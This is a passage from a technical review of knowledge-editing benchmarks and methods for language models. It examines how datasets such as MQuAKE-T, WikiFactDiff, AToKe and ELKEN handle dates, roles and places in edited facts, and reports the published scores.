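To make their scores more reliable, Cohen and colleagues used only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The methods that change a model's weights averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. Putting the new fact in the prompt scored higher, averaging 78 to 90 per cent for GPT-3. On 100 questions about logical consequences, however, GPT-3 declined to answer 49 times, and they counted these refusals as failures. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because an edit that changes a footballer's club without giving a date doesn't establish where he lives.

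### Rules mined from DBpedia

Hand-written rules limit how many relations a benchmark can cover. In June 2026, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, proposed generating the rules automatically:

1. Take the questions from two existing editing benchmarks and identify the people and things they name.
2. Retrieve triples about these from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.
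3. Run AMIE3, a program that searches triples for recurring patterns and turns them into rules.
4. Give the rules and triples to a language model, which writes a question and an answer.

None of the rules they print has a date, though one of their sources, MQuAKE-T, consists of real changes over time. Their main example is

spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) → nationality(Y, Z)

Under the undated rule, an edit that changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should make her husband Australian too. Her marriage to Anthony Havelock-Allan ended in 1952, and she married John Profumo in 1954. The undated rule applies to both husbands, but if she had become Australian in 1953, the overlap rule would support a conclusion only about Profumo.

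Adding dates would not fix this rule, because marrying an Australian doesn't make anyone Australian. AMIE3 finds patterns that are often true, but Moteu Ngoli and colleagues treat them as logical consequences. Some patterns are also unrelated to the question. For example, their paper prints a rule about pages that share a thumbnail picture next to a question about Carl Sagan's occupation, whose answer is "author".

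Most edits would also leave that answer unchanged. In the printed procedure, the language model that writes the questions receives the rules and the DBpedia triples but not the edit. This may explain why Knowledge Neurons, an editing method that adjusts the few neurons that seem to store a fact, scored 1.34 on the edited facts but 14.26 on their supposed consequences. The scores measure word overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A method that had changed very little could produce this pattern.

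Fine-tuning gave the opposite result, scoring 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on consequences in one model. All the tests used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and many of the edits failed. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether newer models can draw conclusions from an edit, with or without dates.

### Whether models know the dates

Testing how an edit affects dated knowledge makes sense only if the model had such knowledge before the edit. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested for such knowledge without editing anything. They used 2,003 popular Wikidata facts covering 86 relations. Each fact had a start and an end before 2021. It also had to last more than three years, which would rule out Liz Truss, and hold in a single period, which would rule out Scott and Dewhurst.

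For each fact, they combined one question with many dates and measured how probable the model found the true object. For Barack Obama, they compared

P(Barack Obama | "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?")

with the probability of the same name after "In 1998". The model wins a comparison if the correct date gives the higher probability. A date is correct if it lies entirely within the period of the fact and incorrect if it lies entirely outside. They left out years that are only partly inside, such as 2009 for Obama. Each fact had on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, divided equally among years, months and days.

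The 18 models tested came from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five most robust won 72 to 83 per cent of comparisons, and even the smallest models did better than chance. Probabilities were highest inside the true period and fell steadily with distance from it. The models had therefore learned roughly when these facts were true.

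The models were much less reliable on single facts. Ammar Khodja and colleagues call a model robust on a fact if it gets every comparison for that fact right. The best model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, was robust on about 10 per cent of facts when the dates were years, and on 6 per cent across years, months and days. Most of the other models were robust on no more than 2 per cent.

This is a very strict standard. If every correct date is compared with every incorrect one of the same precision, a typical fact involves about 270 comparisons. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others, would be robust on only 7 per cent of facts. Real comparisons are not independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but a score of 6 per cent is compatible with fairly good knowledge of dates.

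The models also made errors that are harder to excuse. Even on facts where a model won at least 95 per cent of comparisons, 9 per cent of its errors were on dates at least three times the fact's duration from the middle of its period. For Obama's eight years in office, that means a date before 1989 or after 2037. The five most robust models failed to carry correct answers over from one level of date precision to another in 38 per cent of cases. A model could answer correctly for every year and still fail when the question added a month that made no difference to the answer.

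All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably understate what models of late 2026 can do. The test also covers only dates and doesn't require a model to choose between people. A model can assign Obama a higher probability for 2011 than for 1998 and still name somebody else for 2011. Even so, the results show that models have time-specific knowledge that an edit could damage. They also show that a wrong answer about 2025 after an edit is weak evidence of damage unless the same model answered correctly before the edit.

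## Benchmarks that bring dates back

CounterFact and zsRE leave a model's dated knowledge untested. Since 2023, researchers have built several benchmarks from real changes in the world, and most of these involve dates at some stage. A date qualifier can serve three purposes:

- It can select edits. If a new officeholder's start time falls after a chosen day, the change becomes an edit request.
- It can label facts, for example as out of date or still true.
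- It can be part of what the model must learn, so that the request includes the date and the questions ask about particular times.

Only the third use gives the date to an editing method. A benchmark builder can read millions of start times and still publish undated requests like those in CounterFact.

### From Johnson to Sunak without Truss

The simplest way to find real changes is to compare two copies of Wikidata. For *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared copies from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were changes in how contributors classify things. The *Encyclopédie*, for instance, had been reclassified from "encyclopedia" to "written work". The team therefore picked six relations by hand, such as "head of government", for which a difference probably meant that something had happened in the world.

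MQuAKE-T has 1,868 test cases. Each links one changed fact to others in a chain, so answering the question takes two or more steps. Of these chains, 1,421 have two steps and 447 have more. One edit changes the British head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, which should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?"

Liz Truss is missing because her seven weeks in office fell between the two copies. The 2023 copy may well have listed her as a former prime minister, but comparing the officeholders at two moments leaves out anyone who served in between. The omission doesn't affect a question about April 2023, but it would matter if someone asked the edited model who came before Sunak, since the edit suggests Johnson.

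MQuAKE-T uses no date qualifiers, only the dates of the two copies of Wikidata, and its facts are no longer new. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B answered 60.8 per cent of the two-step questions correctly before any edit, probably because its training data already contained the "new" facts. By December 2026, changing the prime minister to Sunak would give the model the name of the prime minister before last.

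Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, a benchmark mainly about edits from running text, did read the qualifiers. For their dataset WikiUpdate, they took a copy of Wikidata from September 2023 and retrieved the start and end time of each fact. They then grouped the facts by subject and relation and looked for two objects in each group:

1. the object with the last start time before 1 April 2021
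2. the object with the latest start time of all

If the two differ, the first becomes the old object and the second the new one. For the United Kingdom, Johnson started on 24 July 2019 and Sunak on 25 October 2022. Truss started on 6 September 2022, too late for the first condition and too early for the second.

The WikiUpdate record gives 6 September 2022 as Johnson's end time and 25 October 2022 as Sunak's start time, which leaves 49 days with no prime minister in the record. But the question, "Who is the head of government of United Kingdom?", has no date, so the stored times affect neither the request nor the score.

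The rule also treats every change as a replacement, because it compares start times and does not check whether the old fact has ended. If a country joined a second international organisation in 2022 and stayed in the first, the rule would produce an edit replacing the first with the second. Anyone who checked could detect the mistake, because the old object would have no end time.

Scores on WikiUpdate measure only whether the model gives the new object. When the edit was a simple triple, ROME scored 99.63 per cent on GPT-J but 23.99 per cent on the newer Mistral 7B. Putting the fact into the prompt raised Mistral's score to 100 per cent. No score depends on a role or place, since Wu and colleagues retrieved no qualifiers besides dates.

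### Labels in place of dates

WikiFactDiff makes extensive use of dates during its construction, then discards them. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used the qualifiers "start time", "end time" and "point in time" to give each fact an interval of validity. They set a missing start to −∞ and a missing end to +∞, and treated a population measured at time t as valid from t onwards. They then compared each interval with the dates of their two copies of Wikidata, 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023.

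| True on 4 January 2021? | True on 27 February 2023? | Label | Cristiano Ronaldo's teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | New | Al-Nassr |
| Yes | No | Obsolete | Juventus |
| Yes | Yes | Static | Portugal's national team |
| No | No | Ignore | Manchester United |

The first three teams come from WikiFactDiff's own example. Ronaldo's second spell at Manchester United began in August 2021 and ended in November 2022, so it gets the fourth label under WikiFactDiff's definition, and WikiFactDiff removed all facts with that label. Truss's term also lies wholly between the two dates. MQuAKE-T and WikiUpdate omit it as a side effect of how they find changes, whereas WikiFactDiff removes such facts by rule.

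When the labels didn't settle what had happened to a fact, Ammar Khodja and colleagues discarded its whole group. The 327,688 updates that remained fall into six types:

| Type | What changed | Updates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddRelation | An existing subject gained a relation | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| AddEntity | The subject itself is new | 132,857 | 40.5% |
| ReplaceObject | One object replaced another | 32,875 | 10.0% |
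| Archive | All the facts in the group ended | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| AddObject | A new object joined at least one that stayed | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Other | Rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0.8% |

An edit can overwrite history only if there is some, and a new entity such as ChatGPT has none. The danger is mostly confined to replacements and endings, about 11 per cent of the total. (Some AddRelation updates may also have a past, because Wikidata could have lacked a fact that was already true in 2021.)

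WikiFactDiff publishes bare triples with labels that show whether a new object replaces an existing one or is added to it, which CounterFact leaves unclear. An obsolete object next to a new one indicates a succession, and a static object next to a new one indicates an addition. But the data given to an editing method still doesn't include the date of the change.

In the experiments on replacements, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 44.6 per cent of cases before any edit. This is close to guessing, which is unsurprising because many of the pairs are similar figures, such as 125.96 million and 125.44 million for Japan's population. After editing with ROME, MEND, MEMIT or ordinary fine-tuning, the new object had the higher probability more than 99 per cent of the time. The average gap between the two probabilities separated the methods better, at 95.5 percentage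 points for ROME and 64.5 for MEND, but neither measure includes a question about the past.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues filtered out statements with restrictive qualifiers other than dates. This should have removed any statement that holds only for one region or one part of an object, provided Wikidata's contributors have classed its qualifier as restrictive. Qualifiers outside that class, perhaps including Keir Dullea's role in *2001*, were dropped while their triples stayed. Removing the restricted statements makes the remaining triples less misleading, but leaves no role or place qualifiers to test.

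### More facts, fewer qualifiers

Two benchmarks from 2025 are much larger than CounterFact but use qualifiers less than WikiFactDiff does. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a dataset of 506,035 question-answer pairs produced by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. The last of its eight intervals ends on 1 July 2024, four days before Keir Starmer took office.

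They dropped every case in which a subject and relation had several objects, "to avoid ambiguity". This removes most facts for which a role or degree would determine the answer. It would exclude Einstein's two universities and the leaders of any country whose former leaders appear in the data. The remaining questions are less ambiguous, but they cannot test whether a model distinguishes one term or role from another.

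Thede and colleagues had date information for 10,409 of their pairs, about 2 per cent. They used the dates only to analyse the results, and found that the five models they tested did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones. The dates also showed that changes in Wikidata often do not reflect changes in the world. For example, one question is about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

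The main finding is that the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2-7B collapsed within a few hundred successive updates. The best method stored the question-answer pairs outside the model and retrieved the two most similar pairs for each new question. It answered 78.64 per cent of rephrased questions correctly but hardly helped with questions that combined two facts.

A store of this kind would have trouble with a fact that changes twice. If it contained the same question about the British prime minister with the answer "Keir Starmer" from 2024 and "Andy Burnham" from 2026, both entries would match a new question equally well, and neither would have a date to show which is current.

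*UniEdit*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), has 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. It draws on Wikidata's full export, which includes each statement's qualifiers and rank. Chen and colleagues describe these statements as properties with their values, and no step of their procedure uses a qualifier. They kept properties whose value is a date, so a model might have to learn when a bridge opened, but no such property gives the dates of a prime minister's term.

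They created each edit by choosing a subject and picking one of its triples at random. They mention no filter for rank or end time, so if the subject were the United Kingdom and the property "head of government", the "new" fact could be that Boris Johnson holds the office. Their list of twelve features for comparing benchmarks includes aliases, reversed relations and multi-step questions, but no test of time, role or place.

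The more complex questions revealed weaknesses. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, ROME answered 75.81 per cent of the edited prompts correctly but 51.38 per cent of the related ones. On the related prompts, the unedited model had scored 51.81 per cent, and the memory-based method SERAC reached 83.66 per cent.

### Asking about earlier facts

The benchmark AToKe was the first to make dates part of the edit itself. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, distinguished correcting an error from updating a fact that has gone out of date, and argued that a model should remember the old fact in the second case. They write an edit as

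(s, r, o, t_s, t_u) → (s, r, o\*, t_s\*, t_u\*)

where t_s is the start of a fact and t_u its end. The dates don't come from Wikidata's qualifiers. AToKe draws on YAGO3, a database extracted mainly from Wikipedia, and records only years.

Yin and colleagues arranged the facts for each subject and relation in a chain, such as Barack Obama from 2009 to 2017, Donald Trump from 2017 to 2021 and Joe Biden from 2021. They tested GPT-J on every fact in a chain and took the most recent one it recalled as its current knowledge. They dropped chains from which it recalled nothing, which reduced 169,996 chains to 8,820. Each edit therefore starts from a fact that GPT-J recalled, so a wrong answer about that fact after the edit is good evidence of damage.

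To give every model something new to learn, each chain ends with an invented successor, whose term can last until 2028. By late 2026, part of the period covered by these terms has passed, and some of the successors contradict real events in newer models' training data.

The three parts of AToKe differ in the kind of edit:

- **Single edits (SE)** move one step along the chain, for example from Obama to Trump.
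- **Multiple edits (ME)** continue to the end of the chain, one fact after another.
- **Extending edits (EE)** keep the object and postpone its end, for example from Biden until 2022 to Biden until 2023.

AToKe barely tests edits that extend how long a fact holds, which CounterFact's format cannot represent at all. The test question is who is president from 2022 to 2023, and the answer is Biden both before and after the edit. A model could therefore answer correctly without learning the new end date, and the editing method ROME scored 99.93 per cent on this test.

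For the other two parts, the questions cover both facts. After the edit from Obama to Trump, the four main scores work like this:

| Score | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current, explicit time (CES) | Who is US president from 2017 to 2021? | Trump |
| Current, relative time (CRS) | Who is the current US president? | Trump |
| Historical, explicit time (HES) | Who was US president from 2009 to 2017? | Obama |
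| Historical, relative time (HRS) | Who was US president in the previous term? | Obama |

A fifth score, CES-P, uses paraphrases of the CES question. Yin and colleagues also added the dates to the sentences that they used for editing, so ROME and the other methods received more than a bare triple. The history disappeared anyway. These are the results for single edits, in per cent:

| Method | CES | CRS | HES | HRS | HES with METO | HRS with METO |
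|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.47 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 | 30.14 | 30.17 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

Editing with ROME added almost every new fact to the model but erased about 98 per cent of the old ones. After a series of edits to the same chain, models edited with any of the three methods correctly answered fewer than 0.3 per cent of the dated questions about earlier facts. Adding a date to the edit request is therefore not enough to preserve the old facts.

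METO, the remedy Yin and colleagues propose, edits the old fact into the model again along with the new one. It also trains the model to predict the dates, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" continues with "2017 to 2021". This recovers 16 to 30 per cent of the history after single edits. With METO, however, MEMIT's score on dated questions about the new fact falls from 99.66 to 86.4 per cent.

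AToKe records only years, which limits the questions it can include. Johnson, Truss and Sunak were all British prime minister in 2022, so the question of who held the office that year has three right answers. Yin and colleagues removed overlaps from their chains, which would make it hard to keep a term that began and ended in the same year. AToKe also has no field for roles or places. Its most common relation is playing for a sports team, but a record can't show a player's position or that he was only on loan.

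### A memory that stores the dates

Methods that store edits outside the model can add a new fact without overwriting the old one. They then have to choose the right fact for each question. Many choose by similarity of wording, but a question about 2020 looks much like a sentence about 2022.

TEMPLE-MQA, a method that Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, developed, stores each fact as (s, r, o, start, end) in what they call a time-aware graph. It answers a question in four steps:

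1. A language model turns the question into a chain of relations and extracts any dates.
2. The program finds the stored facts about the first subject.
3. It discards facts whose dates don't fit the question.
4. It ranks the rest by how closely their relation and type of object match, and uses the answer as the subject of the next step.

If no stored fact is similar enough, the language model answers from its own memory. An extra field gives the object's type, which the program uses to determine whether "Washington" means a city or a person. This field resembles a qualifier but describes only the object, so it couldn't distinguish two roles that an actor played in the same film.

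AToKe shows the advantage of storing dates. With all the edits in memory at once, TEMPLE-MQA scored 97.95 per cent on dated questions about current facts and 97.25 per cent on those about earlier facts (CES and HES for single edits). PokeMQA, the best method without a graph, scored 90.91 and 62.49 per cent. TEMPLE-MQA's lead is much smaller on MQuAKE-T, whose questions have no dates. With Llama 2 and one edit at a time, TEMPLE-MQA scored 77.56 per cent, PokeMQA 75.43 per cent and ROME 24.89 per cent.

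The high score for earlier facts comes with two reservations. As Cheng and colleagues print the date check, a stored fact passes only if

start of fact ≥ start of question, and end of fact ≤ end of question

so its whole period has to lie inside the period that the question mentions. AToKe's questions name the exact term, such as 2009 to 2017, and pass. But if someone asked who was prime minister in 2021, the check would reject Johnson, because his term ran from 2019 to 2022. An overlap test would accept him. The printed condition may simply be a slip, since their own opening example asks who owned a company in 2020.

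The memory contains the old facts as well as the new ones, so TEMPLE-MQA can look up the history. This is useful, but the score doesn't measure what the language model itself remembers. Results on TEMPLE-MQA's own dataset, TKeMQA, which consists of dated questions with one to four steps, illustrate the difference. With all edits stored and GPT-3.5 as the language model, TEMPLE-MQA answered 80.50 per cent of the multi-step questions but only 33.11 per cent of those about earlier facts, because the memory contained no matching history. On a second version of the data, TKeMQA-HK, it answered 81.61 per cent of the questions about earlier facts, presumably because it could retrieve the history.

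Cheng and colleagues didn't test relative questions, such as who held office in the previous term, because the method needs explicit dates. That requirement also excludes "Who is the prime minister?", which is probably what people ask most often.

### Where methods stood in 2026

*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why ROME and MEMIT lose facts about the past. Both methods change how the model's early layers respond at the last word of the subject's name. Huang and colleagues found that, for 500 facts Llama 3 could date correctly, the model's internal signal at that point was almost the same whichever date the prompt contained, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The date influences the answer mainly in later layers.

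Let k_new and k_old be the signals for a current and an earlier date, and ΔW the change to the weights. The effects of the edit on the two prompts can then differ by at most

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

If the two signals are nearly equal, the edit pushes the answers to both prompts towards the new one. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit that no training objective can overcome. This claim seems too strong, because two signals of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 can still differ by a quarter of that length. METO's partial success with ROME also suggests that separating the dates at this point is difficult but possible.

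The paper's own method, PRISM Edit, relies on the later layers to separate the old and new answers by date. It searches for a single change that gives the new answer for a current date, the old answer for an earlier date and the new answer when the prompt has no date. On Llama 3, it scored 23.3 points higher than the best competing method on temporal consistency and 33.7 points higher on undated questions about the present.

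They tested it on a new dataset, TimeConflict, because they considered AToKe too coarse. (They count nine relations in AToKe, while Yin and colleagues report 13.) TimeConflict has 22,708 records for 24 relations, with dates precise to the day, so it could include Truss. Each record has one object before the change and one after, with their dates, but no role or place.

The most recent figures for AToKe itself, from February 2026, look encouraging, but they measure learning and forgetting instead. Nguyen and colleagues ran their method, CoRSA, on the multiple edits with Llama 3.1. It learned 98.04 per cent of the updates and had a forgetting rate of 27.46 per cent. The corresponding figures were 97.47 and 55.28 per cent for LoRA fine-tuning, and 89.29 and 61.38 per cent for MEMIT.

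"Forgetting" here means worse performance on previously stored facts that the current update doesn't concern. After an edit from Starmer to Burnham, a test for forgetting could show that the model no longer knew who runs Amazon, but not whether it still knew that Starmer was prime minister in 2025. AToKe's historical scores measure the latter. Since CoRSA suppresses the old answer, its historical scores could be poor even with little forgetting. The two sets of results therefore can't show whether methods have become better at preserving historical facts since 2023.

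Undated questions are also a problem because their right answers change without any edit. *Engram Injection* (October 2026) describes a method that stores dated facts in added weights and supplies today's date through a separate clock input. Some of its experiments stop the clock or set it to the wrong time to check that the model uses it. None include ROME or MEMIT, so the method is hard to compare with ordinary editing.

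None of these benchmarks tests qualifiers that give a role or a place. The table shows how each one handles qualifiers, counting YAGO3's dates as equivalent.

| Dataset | Reads | Stores with each fact | Tests | Roles and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-T | No qualifiers, only the dates of two copies | Nothing | Consequences of the current fact | Absent |
| WikiUpdate | Start and end times | Start and end times | Current fact | Not retrieved |
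| WikiFactDiff | Three time qualifiers; other restrictive ones only to remove their triples | Labels: new, obsolete, static | Current fact | Removed, sometimes with the whole triple |
| WikiBigEdit | Dates for 2% of pairs, for analysis | Nothing | Current fact and some consequences | Absent; facts with several objects removed |
| UniEdit | No qualifiers | Nothing | Edited fact and its consequences | Absent |
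| AToKe | Start and end years from YAGO3 | Start and end years | Current and earlier facts | No field |
| TKeMQA | Start and end times | Start and end times | Dated questions with up to four steps | No field |
| TimeConflict | Dates to the day | One date before the change and one after | Current, earlier and undated questions | No field |

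## Replacing the triple with an event or a passage

A dataset with no field for a role or a place cannot test one, but an ordinary sentence can include either. "Keir Dullea plays David Bowman in *2001*" includes the role, and a news report about a new prime minister usually gives the date. Several research groups have replaced the triple in the edit request with a description of an event or a passage of text. They did this mainly to supply context, but the text can also include dates, places and roles.

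### What an edit leaves fixed

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the consequences of an edit. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. The model has also learned that Tokyo is in Japan and that the tower is in France, and these can't both stay true. Either Tokyo stays in Japan and the tower is now there too, or the tower stays in France and Tokyo must be in France. The second conclusion is silly, but the triple doesn't rule it out.

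They call the facts that stay true throughout an edit its deduction anchor. Let K be what the model knows, E the edit and A the anchor. The edit removes the set

D = {p in K : not-p follows from A ∪ E}

and the edited model should know

K' = everything that follows from (K \ D) ∪ E

With "Tokyo is in Japan" as the anchor, the edit implies that the tower is not in France, so it removes the fact that the tower is in France. With an empty anchor, the edit removes only facts that it contradicts by itself. Both facts about countries remain, and together with the edit they form a contradiction. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so K' would contain every statement, true or false.

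The opposite choice is to anchor every fact that the edit doesn't directly contradict. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes everything true. By their printed definitions, though, the anchor now contradicts the edit, so D includes all of K and the model keeps only the edit and what follows from it, which would also be useless.

Liu and colleagues expected a contradiction to make language models less certain, even though it doesn't make them believe everything. They gave models the sentence "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked which country A is in. The probability of the most likely answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better. The sentence was in the prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the test shows how models react to conflicting text, not how editing their weights with ROME affects them.

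### CounterFact edits as events

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to describe an event that would make the new fact true, which implies what stays fixed. They built their benchmark, EvEdit, from CounterFact with GPT-3.5:

1. It discarded edits that no future event could bring about, such as giving the actress Danielle Darrieux a new mother tongue. This reduced 21,918 edits to 15,157.
2. For each remaining edit, it recalled the true fact and wrote an event to explain the change, usually with a date.
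3. For 500 events, it wrote five questions each, one of which the event leaves open. The right answer to that one is "I don't know".

In the printed example, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. One question is which instrument she played until 2023. It can be answered from the event, which describes a change from violin to piano, but not from CounterFact's request.

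No event can change a fact that has only one value for all time, but some edits to such facts survive in altered form. The filtering prompt lists the founding of the band Anaal Nathrakh in Philadelphia as impossible. Yet in one of the printed events the band, "originally created in Birmingham", relocates to Philadelphia, which changes a different fact and leaves the place of founding as it was. An example in another prompt turns Antonella Costa's new place of origin into a family move from Buenos Aires to Kent. The new version has a date and clearer consequences, but it is a different edit.

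To measure uncertainty, Liu and colleagues put either the bare fact or the event in the prompt, sampled five answers y1 to y5 and averaged their log-probabilities:

certainty = (1/5) Σ log P(yi | question, context)

Llama 2 and Mistral models were generally more certain of their answers when given the event instead of the triple. The questions were written from the events, so the event text often contained the answer, but questions written from the triples alone gave a similar result. The measure doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model could be certain of a wrong answer.

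The main experiment used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. An automatic scorer, UniEval, rated from 0 to 1 how consistent each answer was with the event. These are the scores for questions that the event answers, by number of edits:

| Method | 1 | 10 | 59 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 | | |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.340 | | |
| Fine-tuning on the events | | | 0.347 | 0.322 |
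| Events in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.495 | |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.523 | 0.517 |

In Self-Edit, Liu and colleagues' own method, the model writes questions about an event, answers them with the event in view, and then trains on reciting the event before each answer. They report a 56.6 per cent gain in consistency (55.6 in the abstract), which matches the rise from 0.320 to 0.501 when the model had to complete sentences after 100 edits. The method can teach false details. In one of the printed training answers, Yasuda plays the violin professionally for ten years, a figure that is not in the event. The edited model answered "I don't know" to only 32 per cent of the questions that the events leave open.

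ROME and MEMIT were at a disadvantage because they can't take a paragraph as input. GPT-3.5 therefore broke each event into three to six "triples", some with a fourth field, such as "in 2024". None of the four triples printed for Yasuda mentions the violin, so ROME never received the answer to the question about her earlier instrument.

### Events and their consequences

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the ELKEN benchmark in *Event-level Knowledge Editing* to test what follows from an event. They wrote templates for 16 types of event, such as a player's transfer to a club. Three annotators then listed which of 81 Wikidata relations each event would definitely change. A transfer changes the player's club, league, coach and place of residence, and makes the shirt number unknown. The team filled the templates with well-known names, and GPT-3.5 reworded the results as short news reports.

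Further events on topics such as politics and health bring ELKEN to 1,515 edits. About half of its 6,449 factual questions check that unrelated facts stay the same. Another 10,150 questions concern tendencies, such as whether Inter Milan's ticket revenue would rise if Lionel Messi joined. For these, annotators accepted any outcome they considered more than 50 per cent likely. These answers are forecasts that no Wikidata qualifier could confirm or refute.

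The "unknown" answers partly fill a gap in CounterFact, where an edit can't end a fact without naming a successor. If Messi leaves Inter Miami, the event doesn't reveal the next captain, so the right answer is "unknown", as it is for 797 of the 2,171 test questions about changed facts.

But an event can have as few qualifiers as a triple. Peng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep every date and place when rewording, but the transfer template contains only a player and a club. A reader can tell that Messi used to play for Inter Miami but not when he left. One type of event, winning an election, does lead to a question about the previous head of state, which would distinguish a succession from a correction. It occurs only in the training data, so the published results do not include it.

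With the event in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 73.5 per cent of the questions about changed facts correctly, but got every such question right for only 39.0 per cent of events. It scored 79.9 per cent when the answer was a name and 63.6 per cent when it was "unknown". Some questions also required a background fact, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. GPT-4 could recall 95.7 per cent of these facts but answered only 62.0 per cent of the questions correctly, so it often seems to have missed that the event affected the answer. Scores after fine-tuning on the events never reached 5 per cent. All six models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

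### Edits from a passage of text

AKEW, the benchmark that includes WikiUpdate's dated statements, also compares different forms of the same edit. Wu and colleagues supplied each fact as a triple, as a passage that contains it, and as a set of triples that ChatGPT had extracted from the passage. For WikiUpdate, the passages are the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. For CounterFact, ChatGPT wrote them. ROME and MEMIT can't use the passages directly. These are the accuracies on GPT-J, in per cent:

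| Method | CounterFact: triple | Passage | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | Passage | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.67 | 2.67 | 21.03 | 5.06 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 85.95 | 17.85 | 21.23 | 91.47 | 5.16 | 4.22 |
| ROME | 99.59 | | 16.72 | 99.63 | | 2.33 |
| MEMIT | 99.49 | | 16.31 | 99.81 | | 2.25 |
| IKE | 89.64 | 74.15 | 47.08 | 99.06 | 76.10 | 29.43 |

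IKE puts the new information into the prompt with some worked examples. It performed best with passages, but it also did much worse with the extracted triples, even though it changes no weights.

Part of ROME's fall may be because extraction can change a fact's subject. The passage about Rishi Sunak describes him as prime minister "since 2022", but the extracted triple is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom), which drops the date and makes Sunak the subject. ROME ties its change to the subject's name, but the test question is about the United Kingdom.

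Wu and colleagues examined 100 failed MEMIT edits on CounterFact and attributed 22 to incomplete or ambiguous triples. In the other 78, the editing itself failed, which they blame on the number of triples per edit. The model gave an irrelevant answer in 59 of these cases and the old answer in 19.

Methods have since improved. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step from the new information, and reports accuracy above 80 per cent on edits from text, including WikiUpdate. *ManiEdit* (2026) addresses long sequences of such edits. The 2024 figures therefore show that early methods were weak, not that editing from text has a fixed limit.

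### Splitting an event into separate triples

Researchers who want to test ROME on events still have to convert them to triples, and the qualifiers can be lost again at this step. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to split ELKEN's events into triples, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt. The prompt requires every triple to be a complete, independent fact and suggests separate triples for information such as "place, time, role".

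In one of the prompt's three examples, Pete Townshend is pursuing a degree in philosophy at the Royal College of Art, and the output has one triple for the degree and another for the college. In another, Paul Wight founds a company in Bergen and appoints a chief executive, and the output has a triple for each event but omits Bergen.

Take the event "Albert Einstein gained a teaching diploma from ETH Zurich in 1900". Following the instructions and the Townshend example by hand gives:

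- (Albert Einstein, gained the qualification of, teaching diploma)
- (Albert Einstein, graduated from, ETH Zurich)
- (Albert Einstein, graduated in, 1900)

With only one event, a reader can put the parts back together. Now add "Albert Einstein gained a doctorate from the University of Zurich in 1905":

- (Albert Einstein, gained the qualification of, doctorate)
- (Albert Einstein, graduated from, University of Zurich)
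- (Albert Einstein, graduated in, 1905)

All six triples are true, but they no longer show which degree came from which university, or when. Either university could go with either degree, and either year with either university, which makes four possible histories. In general, n events with k parts each, all with different values, can be reassembled in

(n!)^(k − 1)

ways. Three events with three parts give 36. Editing makes this worse, because each request replaces an answer. After the second event, "Albert Einstein graduated from" should continue with "the University of Zurich", and ETH Zurich may disappear altogether.

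GPT-4o could avoid some of this by writing "gained a doctorate from" as the relation, which keeps the degree and the university together. The prompt doesn't forbid that, but the Townshend example suggests doing the opposite. Knowledge-graph formats that treat a statement as a unit don't have this problem.

He and colleagues left out ELKEN's questions about tendencies and had another language model mark the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on questions about what the events changed, in per cent:

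| Method | Form of the edit | One event | Many events in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 7.08 | 7.08 |
| ROME | Split triples | 17.38 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | Split triples | 14.60 | 14.22 |
| Event in the prompt | Full text | 46.20 | 46.20 |
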